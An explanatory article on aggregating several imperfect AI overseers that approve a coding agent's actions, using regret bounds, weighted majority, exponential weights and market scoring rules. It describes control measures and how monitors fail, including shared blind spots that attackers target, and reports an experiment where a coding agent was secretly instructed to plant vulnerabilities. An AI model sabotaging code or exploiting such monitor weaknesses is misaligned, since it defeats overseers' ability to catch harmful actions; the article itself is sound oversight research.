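# Combining many imperfect AI overseers with regret guarantees

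## Overseers, oversight loss and regret

Combining AI overseers means making one decision from the verdicts of several imperfect AI systems that each check another system's work. This is now a practical problem because companies let AI agents write and run code for hours without a person watching, and use a second model to approve the risky steps that a person used to approve. Online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies sequential decisions with feedback in between, has dealt with an abstract version of the problem since the late 1980s. It offers rules whose total error is provably close to that of the best adviser in the group. Most of the difficulty lies in determining whether such a proof amounts to safety.

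OpenAI has deployed an AI overseer for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, but must request approval to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the overseer, a separate agent that now decides on these requests. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the overseer, which approved 713 and denied 7. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of the cases in which the coding agent overreached, for instance by weakening security settings. The team does not expect such systems ever to give deterministic guarantees.

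Anthropic runs a similar check in its own coding tool, where a classifier screens each action before it executes. Anthropic's engineers explain that a fast yes-or-no filter runs first, and the model reasons at length only about the actions it flags. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor slipped one plainly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

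### The running example

Both companies rely on one reviewer to decide whether an action runs. Suppose instead that an operator has 20 AI reviewers, built on different models or given different instructions, and that a software agent proposes 10,000 actions one at a time. Each reviewer votes to allow or block each action, and the operator must make a single decision before the action runs. The operator incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

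Each reviewer here is an *overseer*, meaning any AI monitor, judge, verifier or critic that gives a verdict or score on another system's output or action. The *aggregator* is the rule that turns the 20 verdicts into one decision. Its *oversight loss* is the total cost of its wrong decisions, and it counts harmful actions allowed as well as good actions blocked. Every reviewer has a loss of its own too: the number of actions on which its verdict was wrong, whether or not the aggregator followed it. (Learning theorists call any source of advice an *expert*. The word promises no skill.)

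*Regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed overseer, the single reviewer with the fewest mistakes over all 10,000 actions. If *L* is the aggregator's loss and *L*₁ to *L*₂₀ are the reviewers' losses, then

regret = *L* − min(*L*₁, …, *L*₂₀).

Nobody can know which reviewer has the minimum loss until the run is over. Regret can be negative, since a good way of combining reviewers may have a lower loss than any single reviewer.

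Assigning a loss of 1 to either kind of mistake keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can rank a reviewer that catches most harmful actions below one that allows everything. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer that allows everything has a loss of 100. A reviewer that catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 good actions has a loss of 10 + 99 = 109. An operator who minds harm more than delay has to assign a larger loss to allowing a harmful action than to blocking a good one.

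### Low regret and low loss

Regret is a difference, so it carries no information about the size of the two numbers behind it. Take a panel (the figures are invented) on which every reviewer is bad:

| | Wrong decisions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Best reviewer | 4,000 |
| Other 19 reviewers | 4,200 to 5,000 each |
| Aggregator | 4,100 |
| Regret | 100 |

The aggregator has done nearly as well as anyone could by picking one reviewer and sticking to it, and it has got 41% of the decisions wrong. Now take a panel with one excellent reviewer among mediocre ones:

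| | Wrong decisions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Best reviewer | 10 |
| Other 19 reviewers | 400 to 900 each |
| Aggregator | 310 |
| Regret | 300 |

In the second situation, regret is three times as high as in the first, but the oversight loss is less than a thirteenth as large. An operator would readily choose the second, even though its aggregator made little use of its best reviewer.

### Why a majority vote is not enough

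The obvious way to combine the overseers' verdicts is a majority vote, with a rule for ties (for example, a 10–10 split blocks). The usual argument for it is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which is the starting point of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Under the theorem, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows. For example, nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time.

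The promise of majority voting depends on the reviewers erring independently. Suppose eleven of the 20 reviewers share a blind spot, perhaps for commands hidden in a compressed file, and 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are harmful ones of that sort. If reviewer 7 is always right, the majority's regret is at least 1,000, because it is wrong at least that many times. Over 100,000 actions of the same mix, its regret would be at least 10,000. The vote does not improve over time, because a fixed majority rule makes no use of the reviewers' records. An aggregator that lowers reviewers' weights as they err can keep its expected regret to about 122 for 20 reviewers and 10,000 actions, whatever the actions are.

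In two studies, panels of AI judges scored at best slightly higher than the best single judge, and sometimes lower. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* scored 72.0% on one language inference test, where its best member scored 71.8%, and on another test the best member beat the panel. *SLMJury* (2026), which studied small language models as judges, tested ten three-judge majority panels. The best panel scored 89.61% and the weakest 88.82%, while the best single judge scored 89.55%. The panels did little harm, but an operator who had known which judge was best could have saved the cost of the others. A method with a regret guarantee is useful because it performs close to the best judge without anyone knowing beforehand which judge that is.

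### Why avoid statistical assumptions

One could find the best reviewer by labeling a sample of actions, scoring all 20 reviewers on it, and trusting the one with the highest score. This procedure relies on what Christiano, in *Online guarantees and AI control*, calls a batch guarantee: after enough training cases, a system will perform nearly as well on a new case *from the same distribution* as the best predictor in some comparison class. Christiano thinks this guarantee is more or less impossible to use rigorously in realistic settings, because the data a system receives after training normally differ from its training data.

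The objection is strong for software agents, because their actions change with every new task and model version, and an attacker who plants instructions in a web page will look for the kind that reviewers miss. The reviewers also change. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's classifier, and the company then hardened it. The updated classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so a score from before the update is no longer accurate.

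In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested several ways of combining overseers, including a majority vote. Their coding agent was secretly instructed to plant a vulnerability on some share of its tasks. The ten overseers were separate calls to one weaker model, and each saw the patch and its own random sample of the project's files. The majority vote had an acceptance threshold that moved in response to failures, to hold the rate of sabotage at a chosen target. It held the target while conditions were steady. When the share of tasks with the secret instruction jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 partway through, the sabotage rate under the vote rose well above the target, while their proposed method kept it within about two percentage points of the target.

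An online guarantee, by contrast, covers every sequence of actions, including one chosen by an adversary. Canonne's lecture notes *Learning from Experts* assume nothing about the true answers, and the experts may collude, answer at random or be adversarial. Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives the example of a gambler who sees other people's bets before placing one and learns the result after each race. After relatively few races, the gambler can do almost as well overall as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them and their fortunes are correlated in complicated ways.

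The guarantee is only relative. Blum (1998) explains in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* that, with no assumptions about the quality or independence of the experts, one cannot hope for any absolute level of quality, so the natural goal is to do nearly as well as the best expert.

### From small regret to safety

Anyone who wants to rest the safety of an AI agent on such a rule therefore needs a longer argument than the theorem. It runs like this:

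1. The loss of every overseer's verdict becomes known.
2. Each loss is bounded, and none is ruinous.
3. Comparison with an overseer's recorded losses stays meaningful even if overseers react to the aggregator.
4. At least one overseer is good.

Conclusion: oversight loss is low.

The theorem uses premise 1 and the first half of premise 2. If losses are revealed and lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, regret is small, however honest or good the overseers are. An operator needs the rest of the argument to infer safety from small regret.

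Premise 4 supplies one term of a sum, since the aggregator's loss is the best reviewer's loss plus the regret. If the best of the 20 reviewers makes 50 mistakes and expected regret is at most 122, the aggregator makes at most 172 mistakes on average, or about 1.7% of its 10,000 decisions. This bound depends on the reviewer's record on these 10,000 actions as part of this panel. Evidence that a reviewer is good usually comes from tests in which it worked alone, such as those behind the 89% and 90.3% figures above, so applying that evidence to the panel relies on premise 3.

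Premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it seems. Once someone establishes that an action was harmful, all 20 verdicts can be scored at once. But a blocked action never runs, so the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot produced no outcomes that could show whether the actions would have done damage. Overman and Bayati, whose method also learns from observed losses, concede that in many realistic settings true labels are sparse or come from a separate, fallible judge.

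The theorem bounds total regret, regardless of where the mistakes fall, so it does not protect against ruin. Christiano imagines a predictor that forecasts some trivial detail better than any human could, earns a "point" each time, and uses those points to offset completely wrong answers to the questions that matter. Its overall record remains as good as a human's. In the running example, an aggregator could have a loss 30 lower than the best reviewer's on routine file edits, then allow 30 deletions of customer data that reviewer would have blocked, and finish with zero regret. This would be very unnatural behaviour for a predictor, as Christiano says, but a regret bound alone does not rule it out. A good average over 10,000 actions is no help if one of those deletions is enough to end the business.

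Premise 3 is the least obvious of the four. Regret compares the aggregator's losses with those reviewer 7 incurred *while the aggregator was deciding*. If nobody reacts to the aggregator's decisions, the operator would have had the same losses as reviewer 7 by following reviewer 7 from the start, but if somebody does react, the losses may differ. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves this with a small example that can be adapted to the panel. Suppose the reviewers treat the panel's past decisions as precedents. On the first action all 20 are right, but reviewer 7 gives a bad reason. If the aggregator follows reviewer 7 and puts that reason on file, all 20 reviewers are wrong about every later action; if it follows anyone else, all 20 are right about everything. An aggregator that starts by following reviewer 7 has a loss of 9,999. Every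 reviewer then has the same loss, so regret is zero, even though following reviewer 8 throughout would have produced no loss.

Arora and colleagues point out that a rule can even achieve low regret by learning "how to make its competitors look bad". They propose *policy regret*, which compares the aggregator's loss with the loss it would have suffered had it followed one adviser all along, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted. No rule can keep policy regret small against an opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent decisions, a rule can keep policy regret small by staying with each choice for a batch of rounds longer than that memory, though this slows learning. Later work shares this view of ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says it has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent, and *Minimax-Optimal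 Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls it inadequate in that setting.

Christiano draws the same distinction but favors guarantees that ignore the effect of one's own choices, which he judges easier to obtain and probably more useful for controlling AI. The likely reason is that a system rewarded for foreseeing how its choices change its scores has a motive to influence whoever gives the scores. That is a reason to be careful about what one trains a system to pursue, but a regret of zero still lacks meaning in the example of the bad precedent.

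Steinhardt states that the method will do well as long as at least one of the overseer models given to it does. That overseer has to do well across the whole run. Suppose one reviewer is right about every file operation but guesses about network calls, while another has the opposite strengths. Both may have a high total loss, and the theorem guarantees only that the method's performance will approach that of the better one.

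The method of Overman and Bayati bounds the rate of harm itself, again for any sequence of events, and does not require any overseer to be good in the sense of premise 4. It adds up how far each overseer's score for an action departs from its score for a designated fallback, such as doing nothing, and counts that sum against the action. The sum gets more weight after each observed harm and less after each harmless step. The proof assumes that the sum is above zero for every action other than the fallback and that the fallback never does harm. The loss it bounds does not count good actions that are blocked. In their coding experiment, an agent that always took the fallback, a minimal patch, solved 12.0% of the tasks and sabotaged none. Without oversight, the agent solved 29.0% and sabotaged 55.0%. With the method's sabotage target set at 5%, it sabotaged exactly 5% and solved 14.3%.

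## Weighting overseers by their past errors

A majority vote ignores the reviewers' records. To use them, the operator has to learn after each action which verdicts were wrong. The simplest rule that uses these records also assumes that one of the 20 reviewers never errs. Under this *halving rule*, the operator follows the majority of the reviewers that have made no mistake so far, and drops a reviewer for good at its first mistake. Whenever the aggregator errs, at least half of the remaining reviewers voted for the wrong decision and are dropped. Twenty reviewers become at most ten, then five, then two, then one, and the one left is the reviewer that never errs. The aggregator therefore makes at most four mistakes in 10,000 actions. With *N* overseers, it makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes.

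If every reviewer errs at least once, the halving rule ends up with an empty panel. One fix is to restore the full panel and start again. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) uses this fix and bounds the aggregator's mistakes at about (*L*\* + 1) log₂ *N*, where *L*\* is the number of errors the best reviewer makes. The aggregator can make five mistakes in emptying a panel of 20, so if the best reviewer makes 300 errors, the aggregator could make about 1,500. Each restart also discards the reviewers' records, so a reviewer with 300 errors returns with the same vote as one with 3,000.

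### From dismissal to smaller weights

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) gradually reduced the influence of overseers that made errors instead of dismissing them. Every overseer starts with a weight of 1, and the aggregator chooses the decision with more total weight behind it. The aggregator then multiplies each wrong overseer's weight by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the halving rule again. With any larger β, no single error can eliminate an overseer.

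The analysis of *weighted majority* compares two quantities. When the aggregator errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and that part shrinks by the factor β, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. After *M* mistakes, the total is at most *N*((1 + β)/2)^*M*. The best overseer alone still has a weight of β^*L*\*, and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Taking logarithms gives

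*M* ≤ (*L*\* ln(1/β) + ln *N*) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

If the best of the 20 reviewers makes 300 errors, this comes to 733 mistakes for β = ½ and 663 for the most favorable β, about 0.83. Both are far below 1,500 but still more than twice the best reviewer's total.

No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best reviewer makes. Suppose one reviewer allows everything and another blocks everything. An attacker who can predict the aggregator's decisions sends a harmful action whenever the aggregator will allow it and a harmless one whenever the aggregator will block it. Over 10,000 actions, the aggregator is wrong every time, while one of the two reviewers is wrong at most 5,000 times. Randomizing the decisions removes this problem because the attacker cannot foresee a random draw. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves that the best randomized rule's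 expected number of mistakes is half the classic deterministic bound, up to negligible terms.

### Exponential weights

*Exponential weights* keeps the same weights but uses them as probabilities. For each action, the aggregator draws one overseer at random, with a chance proportional to its weight, and follows that overseer's verdict. An overseer with a total loss of *Lᵢ* so far has the weight

β^*Lᵢ* = e^(−η*Lᵢ*),

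where η = ln(1/β) is the *learning rate*, the number that sets how strongly one error lowers a weight. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, called this rule Hedge and extended it to any losses in a fixed range. An operator can therefore charge a loss of 1 for allowing a harmful action and 0.05 for blocking a good one, and the weights will follow those priorities.

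The random draw is a safety concern because it can allow an action that most of the weight opposes. If reviewers with 10% of the weight want to allow an action, the aggregator allows it one time in ten. An operator who finds this unacceptable can have the aggregator always side with the heavier group. A wrong decision then requires at least half of the weight to be on the wrong side, so the number of mistakes is at most twice the expected number under the random draw, which is the same factor of two as before.

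As before, the proof of the guarantee tracks the total weight. Let *W*ₜ be the total after *t* actions, starting from *W*₀ = *N*, and let *q*ₜ be the share of the weight on reviewers that are wrong about action *t*. The aggregator errs on action *t* with probability *q*ₜ, so its expected loss *L* is the sum of all the *q*ₜ.

1. The weight of the wrong reviewers shrinks by the factor β, and the rest stays put. Hence *W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁(1 − (1 − β)*q*ₜ). The likelier the aggregator was to err, the further the total falls.
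2. For every number *x*, 1 − *x* ≤ e^(−*x*). Multiplying the steps together gives a final total of at most *N*e^(−(1 − β)*L*).
3. The best overseer's weight is β^*L*\*, and the final total is at least that large.
4. Therefore β^*L*\* ≤ *N*e^(−(1 − β)*L*), and taking logarithms gives

*L* ≤ (*L*\* ln(1/β) + ln *N*) / (1 − β).

This is the *fixed-rate bound*, which holds for any β chosen in advance and a run of any length. The four steps don't depend on where the losses come from, so the bound also holds for reviewers that learn during the run.

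A sharper inequality in the second step gives the better-known form of the result. Each action multiplies the total by at most e^(−η*q*ₜ + η²/8), and the same argument then gives, for *T* actions,

regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The term (ln *N*)/η is the cost of being slow to find the best overseer, and it shrinks as the learning rate goes up. The term η*T*/8 is the cost of overreacting to single errors, and it grows with the learning rate. Setting η to √(8 ln *N*/*T*) makes them equal, and the bound becomes

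regret ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

For 20 reviewers and 10,000 actions, the tuned learning rate is about 0.049, so each error reduces a reviewer's weight by a little under 5%. A reviewer that has made 14 more errors than another has about half the other's weight, and one that has made 100 more has less than 1% of it. The two terms of the regret bound are about 61 each, so the regret is at most about 122. With four times as many actions, the bound doubles, so the maximum number of extra errors per action halves, from about 1.2% to 0.6%.

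Following whichever reviewer has the best record so far fails badly if an attacker knows who that reviewer is. If the current leader is wrong about every action and the other 19 reviewers are right, the lead passes from one reviewer to the next, and the aggregator is wrong 10,000 times although no reviewer is wrong more than 500 times. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026) note in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* that exponential weights turns into this follow-the-leader rule as the learning rate goes to infinity, and into a plain average as it goes to zero.

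### How good the bound is

No rule can do much better in general. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the standard argument, in which a separate fair coin toss decides whether each reviewer errs on each action. Any aggregator then averages 5,000 errors in 10,000 actions. The luckiest of 20 reviewers makes about 93 fewer on average, so the expected regret is about 93 even though nobody could have predicted the tosses. Regret therefore partly measures the best reviewer's luck. As the number of reviewers *N* and the number of actions *T* grow, the expected regret in this example approaches √(*T* ln *N* / 2), which matches the upper bound.

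The square root depends on how the operator measures loss. If each reviewer gives a probability that the action is harmful, the operator can use the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what turned out to be true. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, explain that a loss with enough curvature, such as this one, reduces the regret to a constant. For log loss and *N* reviewers, the constant is ln *N*, or about 3 for 20 reviewers, however long the run. But log loss has no upper limit, and is infinite when a reviewer gives probability zero to something that happens. The regret is also measured in units of log loss, so a regret of 3 doesn't mean 3 wrong decisions.

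For yes-or-no decisions, the guarantee improves a great deal when the best reviewer is good. If the operator knows in advance that the best reviewer will make at most *L̃* errors, Freund and Schapire's choice of β gives the *small-loss bound*:

*L* ≤ *L*\* + √(2*L̃* ln *N*) + ln *N*.

If the best reviewer makes 300 errors and *L̃* is set to 300, the small-loss bound is about 345 errors in total, compared with 422 under the general bound. If the best reviewer makes 50 errors, the small-loss bound is about 70, compared with 172. If it makes 10, the small-loss bound is about 21, far below the 310 errors of the aggregator in the earlier invented example. The advantage over the general bound disappears once the best reviewer is wrong on roughly a quarter of all actions.

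The catch is in the words "in advance". An operator rarely knows how many errors the best reviewer will make, and often does not know how long the run will be either. Choosing one β and leaving it alone is simpler, and the fixed-rate bound gives the consequences for 20 reviewers:

| Factor β per error | Best reviewer makes 10 errors | Best makes 300 | Best makes 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 422 | 5,551 |
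| 0.9 | 40 | 346 | 4,244 |
| 0.95 | 70 | 368 | 4,163 |
| 0.99 | 310 | 601 | 4,320 |

A harsh factor such as 0.5 shifts weight to an excellent reviewer almost at once, but it performs badly when every reviewer errs often, because the weights swing with each run of bad luck. A mild factor such as 0.99 keeps the weights steadier but is slow to favor an excellent reviewer.

The fixed-rate bound also multiplies the best overseer's loss by ln(1/β)/(1 − β), which is more than 1 for every β below 1. At β = 0.9, the multiplier is 1.054, so if the best reviewer errs on 3% of actions, the bound settles at about 3.16% however long the system runs. Over ten million actions, that allows about 16,100 extra errors, compared with about 3,900 for a learning rate tuned to ten million actions. To guarantee that regret per action shrinks towards zero, the learning rate must therefore fall as the run gets longer.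 Seldin mentions a simple method, which is to guess the length of the run, then double the guess and start afresh whenever the run exceeds it. Pfitzner and colleagues adjust the rate continuously from the losses seen so far, which increases the regret bound by a factor of less than 2.

### Competing with more than one overseer

The best fixed overseer may be a poor standard. An operator can compare the aggregator against a more demanding one, but each such standard comes with a larger regret bound.

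One candidate benchmark is the best fixed *mixture* of overseers. With yes-or-no losses and a random draw, a mixture can't beat the best single overseer. Following reviewer 7 half the time and reviewer 8 the other half gives the average of their losses, which is never below the smaller of the two. Mixtures matter when reviewers give scores that the aggregator can average. Suppose three reviewers are each completely wrong about a different third of the actions and exactly right about the rest. Each has an average squared error of 1/3. The average of their scores is always two-thirds of the way to the right answer, so its squared error is 1/9, and a cutoff at one half would get every decision right.

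To compete with the best mixture, the aggregator assigns each overseer a penalty based on whether moving the combined score towards that overseer's score would have lowered the loss. Pfitzner and colleagues give a regret bound of √(2*T* ln *N*) for this method when penalties are between −1 and 1. The bound is about 245 in the running example, twice the bound for competing with a single overseer.

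Pfitzner and colleagues' data show how much a mixture can reduce error when the forecasts' errors partly cancel. They combined up to eleven temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations over about three and a half years. The plain average had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.41°C, and the best single forecast for each station and lead time had 1.37°C. Exponential weights reached 1.27°C without the adjustment for mixtures, so their regret against the best single forecast was negative. The best fixed mixture in hindsight had 1.23°C. Two methods with more refined theoretical guarantees did worse than exponential weights, at 1.31°C and 1.38°C, and Pfitzner and colleagues conclude that bounds alone are not enough to choose a method. Averaging works well when forecasts err in opposite directions, but it would help much less with reviewers who share a blind spot.

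We might instead want the aggregator to match the best overseer on each *stretch of time*. Ordinary exponential weights does this badly because it counts old errors as much as recent ones. Suppose reviewer 7 falls 1,000 errors behind reviewer 8, and then its developer replaces the underlying model with a much better one. Reviewer 7 now has to make 1,000 fewer errors than reviewer 8 before the two have equal weight, and the aggregator will mostly ignore it until then.

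The remedy is to stop any weight from getting too close to zero. Littlestone and Warmuth already had a version that leaves a weight alone once it is a small enough part of the total. The more common method, called *fixed share*, takes a small fraction σ of the total weight after each action and divides it equally among all overseers. Jun and Ohn prove a bound for this rule on any interval of the run. The *interval regret*, meaning the aggregator's loss on the interval minus that of the overseer that was best on it, is of order

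√(*I* ln(*N* × *I*)),

where *I* is the number of actions in the interval.

For a stretch of 1,000 actions and 20 reviewers, their argument combined with the sharper inequality used above gives a bound of about 77 extra errors. An operator who knew when the stretch began and restarted exponential weights then would have a bound of about 39, half as large. At these settings, every reviewer keeps at least one part in 20,000 of the total weight, and a reviewer at that minimum needs to make about 32 fewer errors than the leader to draw level, instead of 1,000. The settings depend on the length of the stretch, so the operator still has to decide how quickly the aggregator should be able to shift weight between reviewers. Over ten such stretches, the bound adds up to about 770 extra errors, compared with 122 for a single fixed reviewer. The larger bound is worth accepting only if the best reviewers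 in each stretch together make at least about 650 fewer errors than the best fixed reviewer.

### Overseers that abstain

The earlier example of two specialists, one always right about file operations and the other about network calls, shows a limit of the theorem. If half of the 10,000 actions are of each kind and each specialist guesses outside its field, each makes about 2,500 errors. The guarantee then allows the aggregator about 2,620 errors, even though at least one specialist is right about every action.

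Letting overseers abstain closes this gap. Learning theorists call an overseer that abstains on some actions a *sleeping expert*. In *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) trace the model to two papers from 1997. On each action, the aggregator divides the probability among the overseers that vote, in proportion to their weights. It measures regret against each overseer only on the actions where that overseer voted.

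The ordinary proof covers this case if an overseer that abstains is assigned a loss equal to the aggregator's own expected loss. The difference between their losses on that action is then zero, so only the actions the overseer voted on count in the comparison. In the example, the aggregator makes at most 122 errors on file operations and at most 122 on network calls, or about 245 in total instead of 2,620.

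The reviewers don't have to identify their own strengths. Sun and colleagues describe a construction that pairs every predictor with every group of cases and treats each pair as a separate expert, active only for cases in its group. With 20 reviewers and ten types of action, there are 200 pairs. The bound for each type rises from 122 to about 163, and the aggregator is guaranteed to come close to the best reviewer for each of the ten types at once. The types may overlap, so a single command can count as both a file operation and a deletion. Sun and colleagues prove that the more obvious method, which splits the actions into every possible combination of types and finds the best reviewer for each combination, performs poorly when there are many groups.

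The price of specialization is slower learning about rare things. Sun and colleagues give a sharper bound whose size depends on how often an overseer votes, of order

√(*A* × (ln *N* + ln ln *T*)),

where *A* is the number of actions on which it votes. Leaving aside a constant factor of at least 1, a reviewer that votes on 500 of the 10,000 actions gets a bound of about 51 extra errors, or a tenth of its votes. One that votes on 20 actions gets a bound of about 10, which is half of them. A specialist in some rare and dangerous kind of command may therefore be always right, and the guarantee would still let the aggregator go wrong on half of those commands.

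### The cost of a larger panel

All these bounds depend on the size of the panel only through its logarithm. The best overseer starts with 1/*N* of the total weight, and errors by the others shrink their weight by a constant proportion. Each doubling of the panel therefore adds the same amount of weight to remove, proportionally, as one more round of halving does in the simplest rule. Going from 20 reviewers to 40 raises the regret bound from 122 to 136. A thousand reviewers would bring it to 186, and a million to 263. Computation, however, grows in proportion to the number of reviewers. For losses with enough curvature, *Locally-Adaptive Nonparametric Online Learning* (2020) shows that only overseers that vote at least once add to the regret bound, so a long list of specialists that never vote does not raise it.

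An operator with a reason to trust one reviewer can give it more starting weight. The ln *N* in the regret bound then becomes the logarithm of 1 divided by the best overseer's initial share. Giving one trusted reviewer half of the weight, and dividing the rest equally among the other 19, lowers the bound against the trusted reviewer from 122 to about 75 and raises it against each of the others to about 136. The bound also falls when several reviewers are good. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if *k* overseers all do as well as *L*\*, then ln(*N*/*k*) replaces ln *N*. With five equally good reviewers among 20, the bound is about 83.

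Adding overseers does not necessarily lower the loss. Each new overseer raises the regret bound, but it lowers the best overseer's loss only if it outperforms every overseer already on the panel. Suppose the best of the 20 reviewers makes 300 errors and the operator adds 980 more reviewers. If none of the new reviewers makes fewer than 300 errors, the loss bound rises from 422 to 486. The bound falls below 422 only if one of them makes fewer than about 236.

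Adding reviewers can lower *L*\* without making the aggregator more accurate. If all verdicts are coin tosses, the luckiest of 20 reviewers makes about 4,907 errors and the luckiest of 1,000 makes about 4,838, but the aggregator's expected number of errors is 5,000 in both cases.

When the aggregator averages scores, a new reviewer can help without being the best. Pfitzner and colleagues use the identity that the squared error of the weighted average equals the weighted average of the individual squared errors minus the weighted spread of the individual scores around the combined one. A new reviewer that is about as accurate as the others but disagrees with them therefore reduces the error. In their data, performance improved as they added forecasts, mostly because of corrected versions of the main weather models and only slightly because of five further forecasts from a single system. An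 exact copy of an existing reviewer adds no new scores and can only shift weight towards the scores it repeats.

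## Pooling overseers' judgments through a market maker

Under exponential weights, the operator tracks each reviewer's record and sets its influence. In a prediction market, trading determines that influence instead. Participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. Such markets have a good record with human traders. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, which forecast US presidential elections more accurately than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons.

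For the panel of 20 AI reviewers, a contract could pay 1 point if the proposed action turns out to be harmful. A price of 0.9 would mean an estimated 90% chance of harm. An operator who assigns a loss of 1 to allowing a harmful action and 0.05 to blocking a good one should block whenever the price is above about 0.048, because allowing the action then has a higher expected loss than blocking it.

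### Paying for honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster based on the probability it reported and the actual outcome. The rule is *proper* if reporting what it believes maximizes the forecaster's expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected payment.

The simplest rule, under which a reviewer earns the probability it gave to the correct answer, is not proper. Suppose the reviewer believes there is a 70% chance of harm. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 if the action is harmful and 0.3 if it is harmless, or 0.58 on average. Reporting 100% earns 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, or 0.7 on average, so the reviewer does better by exaggerating.

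The logarithmic rule removes this incentive. Its score is *b* times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth, where *b* is a positive number that sets the scale. With *b* = 1, the score is the log loss with its sign reversed, and the same reviewer expects −0.61 from reporting 70%, −0.76 from reporting 90%, and minus infinity from reporting 100%. The quadratic rule, which rewards the reported probability of the truth and subtracts a term for the squares of all the reported probabilities, is also strictly proper.

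Scoring the reviewers separately still leaves the operator with 20 probabilities to merge, and Hanson reports that theoretical results on merging probabilities are mostly discouraging. A merging rule can satisfy two conditions that seem reasonable only if it adopts one reviewer's probabilities and ignores the rest. The first condition is that two events which every reviewer considers independent stay independent in the merged estimate. The second is that the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after the merging.

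Participants in a market can see and respond to one another's estimates, but ordinary markets have two problems. Each trade needs both a buyer and a seller, so if only one reviewer has information about an action, the price may never reflect it. One participant's gain is also another's loss, so rational participants who care only about profit should refuse to trade with each other.

### The logarithmic market maker

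Hanson's *market scoring rule* avoids both problems by using a single shared estimate that any participant may change at any time. Once the outcome is known, whoever changed the estimate receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced. The reviewer can't affect the earlier estimate, so if it considers only its current report, it does best to report its honest belief. In the logarithmic version, moving the probability of what actually happens from *p* to *p*′ earns

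*b* ln(*p*′/*p*).

Suppose *b* = 100 and the estimated chance of harm starts at 0.5. One overseer moves it to 0.9, and then a second moves it to 0.8.

| | Payment if harmful | Payment if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First overseer, 0.5 to 0.9 | +58.8 | −160.9 |
| Second overseer, 0.9 to 0.8 | −11.8 | +69.3 |
| Total | +47.0 | −91.6 |

The first overseer gains 58.8 points if it is right and loses 160.9 if it is wrong, so the move gains points on average only if the chance of harm is above about 73%. An overseer that puts the chance at 70% would expect to lose about 7 points by moving the price to 0.9 and to gain about 8 by moving it to 0.7.

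The totals are the same as if one overseer had moved the estimate straight from 0.5 to 0.8. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total the operator awards depends only on the first and last estimates, however many overseers take part. If all *n* outcomes start equally likely, the true outcome's probability can rise at most from 1/*n* to 1. The operator's greatest possible loss is therefore *b* ln *n*, or 69.3 points in the example. This loss is a subsidy that gives a lone informed reviewer a reason to take part.

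The same rule can run as a *market maker*, an automatic trader that quotes prices and moves them as participants buy and sell. Let *qᵢ* be the number of contracts on outcome *i* that participants hold. The *cost function*

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + … + e^(*qₙ*/*b*))

gives the total amount that participants have paid, up to a constant, and a trade costs the change in *C*. The price of one more tiny piece of contract *i* is

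*pᵢ* = e^(*qᵢ*/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + … + e^(*qₙ*/*b*)).

These prices always add up to 1. To move the price of "harmful" from 0.5 to 0.9, the first overseer buys 219.7 "harmful" contracts for 160.9 points. If the action is harmful, the contracts pay 219.7 points, for a profit of 58.8.

The number *b* sets how many points it takes to move the price. With *b* = 10, an overseer could make the same move for 16.1 points, and the operator would lose at most 6.9, but overseers would earn little for checking carefully. The operator can also reduce the expected subsidy by starting from a realistic price. If 1% of actions are harmful and the price starts at 0.01, the expected subsidy is at most 5.6 points per action at *b* = 100. However, the operator's worst-case loss rises to 461 points, which occurs when the market identifies a harmful action with certainty.

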